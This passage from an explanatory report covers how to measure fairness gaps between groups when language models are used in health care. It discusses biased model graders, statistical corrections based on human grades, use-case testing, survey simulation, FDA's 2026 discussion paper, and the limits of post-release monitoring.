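Differences like this have turned up in real graders. Truong and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American English than for text in White Mainstream English, and they often favored text in White Mainstream English.

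The clearest recent evidence on grading health answers concerns language. HealthBench's criteria are all in English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that when the user wrote in Spanish, answers in English often scored higher than answers in Spanish, even though someone who reads only Spanish could not understand the English answers. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish answers. These checks were exploratory, and because of their results the study limited its main tests to English.

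This makes comparisons between languages hard to interpret. In *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 44.6% on a Japanese version of HealthBench, compared with 47.9% in English. The Japanese answers may have been worse, the grader may have been harsher on Japanese text, or some of the criteria may not have suited Japanese medicine.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026) dealt with this by adapting the benchmark to Japan and checking its model judges against Japanese doctors. Two doctors first graded the same 911 criteria, and their agreement, an F1 of 0.756, became the reference for the judges. Their scores for the same answer still differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

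Routine software choices can also affect comparisons between groups. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts a criterion as "not met" if the judge's output is unreadable. This rule is cautious for a single score, but if a judge produced unreadable output more often for one language, answers in that language would look worse.

### Correcting the judge with human grades

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs for each group, simple algebra removes the false gap:

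true failure rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Sensitivity is the share of bad answers the judge catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. In the example, this gives

- Group A: (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 10%
- Group B: (19.8% − 12%) ÷ (90% − 12%) = 10%

The correction works only if the evaluator uses each group's own error rates. If the evaluator applied the average false alarm rate of 8.5% to both groups, the corrected failure rates would be 6.1% and 13.9%, and the false gap would grow from 6.3 points to 7.7.

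The evaluator also has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have graded. Suppose doctors find 100 good answers to group B, and the judge wrongly flags 12 of them. The margin of error on that 12% false alarm rate is about 6 points either way, so group B's corrected failure rate could be from about 2% to 17%. Running the judge on another million answers wouldn't narrow this range. If doctors had found 1,000 good answers instead of 100, the margin of error would be about 2 points.

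Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is another way to combine many judged answers with a few human grades. Kawano and colleagues' method for small groups builds on it. The basic formula is

estimate = judge's average on the answers that only it graded + (human average − judge's average on the answers both graded)

Suppose the judge flags 19.8% of 5,000 answers to group B as bad. Doctors and the judge both grade another 300, chosen at random. The doctors mark 30 as bad, and the judge flags 60, including 27 of those 30. The judge's rate is therefore 10 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimated rate of bad answers is 19.8% − 10% = 9.8%.

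In this case, adding the 5,000 judged answers makes the result less precise. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 points, while the doctors' 300 grades alone give an estimate of 10% with a margin of 3.4 points. The judge makes so many mistakes that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the extra answers remove.

A later version of the method solves this by giving the judge a weight, w:

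estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on its 5,000 answers − judge's average on the 300)

If w is 1, this is the same as the first formula, and if w is 0, the judge has no effect. The best weight here is about 0.42, which reduces the margin to about 2.8 points. Without the judge, that precision would take about 440 human grades, so the judge saves the doctors about a third of the work, and a more accurate judge would save more.

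Each group again needs its own human grades, because subtracting the judge's average error across both groups from each group's rate would leave the false gap of 6.3 points unchanged. With 300 human grades for each of the 600 intersectional cells described earlier, the doctors would have to grade 180,000 answers.

Both corrections also treat the human grades as correct. If the doctors are harsher on answers in one dialect, the corrected results will be too. Truong and colleagues recommend choosing graders whose backgrounds reflect all the groups the system affects. The evaluator can then check whether graders from different backgrounds grade the same answers differently.

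## Limiting the test to one defined use and monitoring it after release

Grading answers for every group takes a lot of work, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to repeat it for each task users think of. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarize clinical notes has one task to grade and knows which patients the notes describe, so it has much of what made the screening tool testable.

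### A model plus a population of prompts

*An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness* (Bouchard, 2024) defines a use case as a language model paired with a known population of prompts. "Known" means that the tester has information about the prompts and can draw a representative sample. One such population is clinical notes with an instruction to summarize them. Using the same model to answer customers' emails would be a different use case, as would using a different model to summarize the same notes. The impossibility argument of Anthis and colleagues is much weaker for a use case defined this way, because the argument depends on the model having no fixed population or task.

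What to measure then depends on the task and on whether any prompt contains a word that refers to a group, such as "he" or "mother".

| Task | No prompt mentions a group | Some prompts mention a group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or summarizing text | Toxicity | Toxicity, stereotypes and differences within counterfactual pairs |
| Sorting inputs into categories | Gap in an error or selection rate if each input belongs to a person, otherwise nothing | Gap in an error or selection rate |
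| Recommending items | Nothing | Differences within counterfactual pairs |

The middle row is the hospital's original test. Suppose a company uses a model to label customer feedback as positive or negative and calls back the unhappy customers. Each piece of feedback comes from a person, so the company can compare error rates between groups of customers, as the hospital did with its patients.

For free text, the evaluator still has to choose a scorer and a way to combine its scores. One of Bouchard's toxicity measures is the share of responses that are toxic, and another is the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic response in several tries. If each response has a 2% chance of being toxic and the evaluator collects 25 responses per prompt, the first measure is 2% and the second is about 40%. Reports that compare groups need to use the same measure and number of tries.

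Bouchard tried the framework on six uses, pairing each of two models with three sets of prompts, and found that bias varied substantially between uses. This agrees with the RUTEd results, where a model's ranking on bedtime stories did little to predict its ranking on English exercises.

The framework could lead an employer to skip counterfactual tests that it needs. A list of group words would not catch the name Diego Hernandez, so the employer could wrongly conclude that its résumés never mention a group. Bouchard also suggests that these tests may be unnecessary if a person reviews every output and can deal with any bias. That is too optimistic for summaries, because a manager who reads Hernandez's summary can't see that another candidate with the same résumé got a more favorable one.

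### Kidney patients at the edge of the guidelines

Limiting a test to one defined use can make free-text answers countable again. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when a patient with chronic kidney disease isn't getting a drug that could protect the kidneys. Of the 100 fictional patients they used, 75 lacked at least one such drug, for a total of 105 omissions, and the other 25 were decoys with nothing to add.

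Each of four models reviewed every patient three times at a temperature of 0. The researchers reduced each response to the drug classes it identified as missing. Three classes allow only eight combinations, and every case has an entry in the answer key, so the four boxes of the confusion matrix can be filled in again.

The subgroups were mostly stages of disease. All four models found 97% to 100% of the omissions in two of the drug classes. The third class was renin-angiotensin system inhibitors, which are blood pressure drugs. The researchers included 20 patients with almost no remaining kidney function who weren't taking any of these drugs, and counted each as an omission. The models differed greatly on these patients.

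| Model | Suggested the drug | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 of 20 (85%) | 64–95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |

An overall score would have hidden much of this. A model that found all 85 of the other omissions and only two of these would still have a detection rate of 83%.

Low scores in the table show a more cautious policy, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. The main international guideline recommends starting these drugs only at earlier stages of the disease. Yeh and colleagues wrote the rule for the sickest patients themselves and deliberately didn't tell the models about it. In all 48 cases where a model didn't suggest the drug, it gave a reason. GPT-5.4 withheld it from the nine patients on dialysis and suggested it for the other 11. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld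 it from patients not on dialysis, citing the risk of high potassium or sudden kidney injury. A hospital has to decide which policy it wants before it can call either one an error.

The near-perfect scores on the other two classes are less impressive than they look, because the prompt stated most of the criteria for prescribing those drugs. In addition, a single researcher wrote the whole answer key. Two kidney specialists agreed perfectly when they applied it to a sample, but both could see the key as they worked.

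Counting drug classes does not detect faults in the explanations, so the researchers recorded those separately. DeepSeek R1 gave clinically incorrect reasoning in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in none. The researchers also measured how much the lists of missing drugs overlapped between runs, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If one run names two drugs and the next names only one of them, the similarity is 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

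The study didn't compare men and women, because 20 boundary cases were too few. About two-thirds of the fictional patients were men, so the 20 cases probably included about seven women. One changed answer would move the women's rate by about 14 percentage points. But more fictional patients are easy to create, and the same patient can appear once as a man and once as a woman. The main burden is the time specialists need to grade the extra answers.

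### Testing a model against a real survey

Some uses have a correct answer for every group. For example, survey organizations and market researchers have begun to ask language models how different groups would answer a question, and they can check the models' predictions against those groups' answers in a real survey.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. An estimate worth 11 respondents is about as accurate as one from a survey of 11 randomly chosen members of the group. On a question that splits the group evenly, the standard error of that survey estimate is 50 ÷ √11, or about 15 percentage points.

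The study compared the models with the simple method of assuming that every group matches the overall survey result. On one set of poll questions, this method was as accurate as surveying 11 respondents. The three smallest open models were less accurate, equivalent to only 3 to 9 respondents, even with the overall result in their prompts. Two larger open models, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.8-27B, were more accurate, equivalent to 14 and 20.

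The study repeated its comparisons on other data, including 36 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, with results for 20 demographic and political groups. Each group had the equivalent of at least 268 respondents. In that survey, the overall result was worth 36 respondents, which means the groups were closer to the average.

A better way to use a model is to keep the survey's overall result and take only the difference between groups from the model:

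group estimate = survey's overall result + (model's figure for the group − model's figure for everyone)

Suppose the survey finds 60% support for a policy, while the model estimates 70% for everyone and 78% for people over 65. The corrected estimate for the older group is 60 + (78 − 70) = 68%. The model's overall figure is 10 points too high, but that error cancels out if its figure for the older group is too high by the same amount.

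This works better when the correlation ρ between the two errors is higher. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 10 points, the result is 4.5 points when ρ is 0.9 and 14 points when ρ is 0. In the study, asking GPT and Claude models about the group and about everyone in separate calls greatly weakened the method, reducing it to the equivalent of between 14 and 65 respondents. Asking both questions together kept the errors more correlated.

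The test also has to measure accuracy for each group separately from accuracy about the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 65% of another support a policy. An estimate of 60% for both is wrong by 5 points for each group and misses the gap between them. A model that estimates 48% and 62% is also wrong by 5 points on average, but its estimates show that the second group is more supportive. A company that wants to know which group to approach should prefer the model.

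*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models could predict the direction of 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise. In 14% to 20% of cases, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted exactly the national figure for the group. Counting those cases as half right, the two models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. When the Claude models predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time.

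*Necessary for What?* (2026), however, found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. Good average agreement with a survey can hide these errors.

A model can match more individuals' answers and still estimate the group's distribution of answers less accurately, as the title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) indicates. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that answers "yes" for everybody is right about 60% of the individuals but estimates support at 100%. A model that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time gets the group's support right but matches only 52% of individuals.

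Any such test also needs a fair comparison with conventional methods. The comparison proves little if only the language model has the overall survey result. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of this research, records whether each study gave conventional methods the same information as the model.

### Setting the acceptable gap in advance

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, propose that hospitals manage language models as they manage powerful drugs, with a standing committee and a list of approved uses. Each use would start with a written statement of the task, the users, the patients, the inputs and outputs, and what the hospital forbids. This is close to Bouchard's definition but adds the users and patients, and a use defined this way still needs a tolerance.

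The hospital would then set the largest acceptable gap between the best-served and worst-served groups before testing. The gap could be measured as a difference or a ratio, in the rate of errors or of harmful omissions. If it exceeded the limit, the hospital would have to fix the problem or delay the launch. Patil and colleagues would set stricter limits for triage than for paperwork, but they don't suggest any numbers.

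Setting the limit before the test stops a hospital from finding a gap of 7 points and then deciding that 8 is acceptable. But comparing the best group with the worst can show a large gap even when the true failure rates are equal. Suppose a hospital tests ten groups with 200 answers each, and the true failure rate is 10% in every group. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 6.5 points between the highest and lowest observed rates, so the model would usually fail a 5-point limit.

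Small groups create the opposite risk if the hospital passes any model that shows no statistically significant gap. With 50 answers per group and failure rates near 10%, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so this rule would pass models with serious problems. A safer rule passes a model only if the gap's whole confidence interval falls within the limit. Under that rule, the hospital can't pass a model until it has enough data, and many hospitals will never have enough for their smaller groups.

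Patil and colleagues propose pooling results across hospitals or through shared registries. This would also help hospitals with few specialists, which might benefit most from these models but are least able to test them.

But pooling can create a false gap. In this invented example, one hospital's version of a tool fails for 5% of patients and the other's fails for 15%, with no difference between groups at either hospital.

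| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at hospital 1 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Failures at hospital 2 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Pooled | 35 of 500 (7%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

The pooled 6-point gap exists only because most of group B attends the second hospital. It's a real disadvantage for those patients, but changing how the model treats group B wouldn't fix it. The hospitals should compare the groups within each site before combining the gaps. They should also check that both sites are testing the same use, since different instructions or record systems may be why the failure rates differ.

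### FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA says it isn't meant to change policy or set expectations about the evidence companies submit.

FDA recognizes that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). But for subgroup testing, finding a representative sample of prompts and marking the answers are much harder problems than the size of the range.

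FDA's alternative is to assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who also can't be tested on every possible case. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five dimensions of competence. The examples in the table come from a more detailed account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.

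| Dimension | What a test might check |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations |
| Analytic capabilities | Follow-up questions, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function |
| Safety behavior | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty |
| Communication | Language that patients understand, empathy |
| Generalizability | Repeated runs, reworded prompts, performance across subgroups |

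Subgroup performance, one of ten more specific elements in the paper, covers dialects, accents and literacy levels as well as demographics. Every dimension needs results by group, not only generalizability, because a device could answer questions about the guidelines equally accurately for everyone and still miss emergencies more often when patients describe them in a dialect.

The test would apply to the finished device. A good score for the underlying language model wouldn't be enough, as Bouchard's definition also implies. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

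After the exam comes clinical confirmation, which checks the device with real patients or in realistic conditions. Innolitics describes five ways to do this:

- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the device processes current cases but nobody uses its outputs for care
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its outputs on real cases
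- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomized trial

According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment is especially useful for a subgroup test because the prompts come from the actual population and a failure can't hurt anyone. Actors can stand in for groups that rarely appear in the hospital's data, though acting introduces stereotypes.

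For questions with no single correct answer, FDA also suggests comparing the device with clinicians. It might have to do as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". This standard is sensible for overall quality, but it could allow a large gap between groups. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of urgent cases in group A and 20% in group B, and the device misses 10% and 19%. The device does at least as well as the clinicians for both groups, yet it misses nearly twice the share of urgent cases in group B as in group A. A separate limit on the gap would flag this difference. Regulators might still want to approve the device, because rejecting it would leave group B with slightly worse care.

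A company can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the language model decides. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc in December 2025 that pairs a language model, which handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol. A company can run an ordinary subgroup performance test on the outputs of such a protocol.

### Where the pass mark comes from

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, makes the most important criticism of the paper. A device's acceptance criteria normally follow from its design requirements, which state what the device has to do and for whom. Lenz points out that FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary and whose behavior may keep changing. She says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing.

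Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that FDA expects companies to specify their rubrics, expert graders and acceptance criteria in advance. But a company could set its tolerance at 2 points or 20 points, and setting it in advance doesn't make it right. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) raises the related complaint that FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny each level of risk requires.

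The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, but asks FDA to refine this approach and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

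RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators later discussed their plans for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston. FDA was still planning to develop a policy when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) summarized the comments on November 3. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

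### What monitoring can detect

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one set of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with such devices, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about how little a single study covers. The argument against the trade is that patients suffer the consequences of any failure that monitoring discovers. Lenz adds that FDA has allowed for this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

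The paper describes three kinds of monitoring, and each can produce results by subgroup.

Periodic re-benchmarking runs the original test again and compares the scores with the original pass marks. Because the test cases already have group labels, it can show that a model has become worse for one group on those cases, but not that the device's users have started asking different questions.

In the second approach, clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month, and 4% of its patients belong to group B. That gives 40 answers for the group. If the normal failure rate is 5%, the hospital expects two failures a month and might set an alarm at six. The alarm would go off by chance about once in six years for one such group, or about every six months across a dozen. If the failure rate rose to 15%, the alarm would have a 57%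 chance of going off in the first month, so large changes are detectable even in a small group. But a rise from 5% to 7% could go unnoticed for a long time. Reviewing more of group B's answers would help, though the hospital would have to correct for the extra sampling when it calculates an overall failure rate.

The third approach is drift monitoring, which means checking for gradual changes in performance. In the same hospital, the increase in group B's failure rate from 5% to 15% would raise the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points, so the alarm needs to run on each group separately.

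### What monitoring misses

A hospital can only split its results by attributes it has recorded. Medical records usually include age and sex, but they may not include literacy, disability or the dialect a patient writes in. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to monitor results by age, sex, literacy, disability, income, insurance and whether patients live in rural areas. They don't ask hospitals to monitor dialect on its own.

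Guessing the missing attribute from a patient's text or name puts some patients in the wrong group, which can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, their failure rates are 5% and 15%, and the guess is right 80% of the time for each. The patients labelled A then have a failure rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, and those labelled B have a rate of 13%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. Asking a random sample of patients for the attribute avoids this error, but those who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

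Monitoring based on complaints also misses failures that nobody reports. FDA notes that patients may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer, which is one reason it considers devices for patients riskier than those for professionals. Suppose a device fails 10% of people in both groups, but group A reports one failure in five and group B reports one in 20. The complaint rates would be 2% and 0.5%, so the device would look four times worse for group A. If the failure rate for group B then doubled, its complaint rate would rise to only 1%, still below group A's. Random review of answers doesn't depend on complaints, but it can't show what a patient did after reading the advice.

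Much of the medical use of chatbots happens outside hospital monitoring. Patil and colleagues say that most of it happens when patients consult general-purpose chatbots directly. The chatbot companies have records of those conversations, but they often know neither the medical outcome nor which group the user belongs to.

There is also disagreement about who should do the reporting. On September 30, 2025, FDA asked for comments on the real-world performance of AI devices (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

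Model updates make this harder because many devices rely on a language model from another company, which can change the model without the device maker doing anything. A hospital that runs its benchmark once a month could use a changed model for weeks before finding out. Innolitics proposes rerunning the tests every night, which would catch a change sooner if it affected the results on the test cases. Patil and colleagues recommend that hospitals require notice of updates, keep records of model versions, and test again whenever the model, prompt or reference documents change.

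The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which the developer of a language model could give the agency confidential information that device makers may then cite. Innolitics says the file could include results by subgroup and a commitment to announce updates. The FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

Updates weaken evidence about small groups the most, because that evidence takes longest to collect. At 40 reviewed answers a month, the hospital needs about 11 months to collect the 430 per group required to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. If the model changes every three months, the hospital never collects more than 120 answers from one version. It can combine answers from different versions only by assuming that the updates didn't change the group's failure rate, which is what the monitoring was supposed to check.
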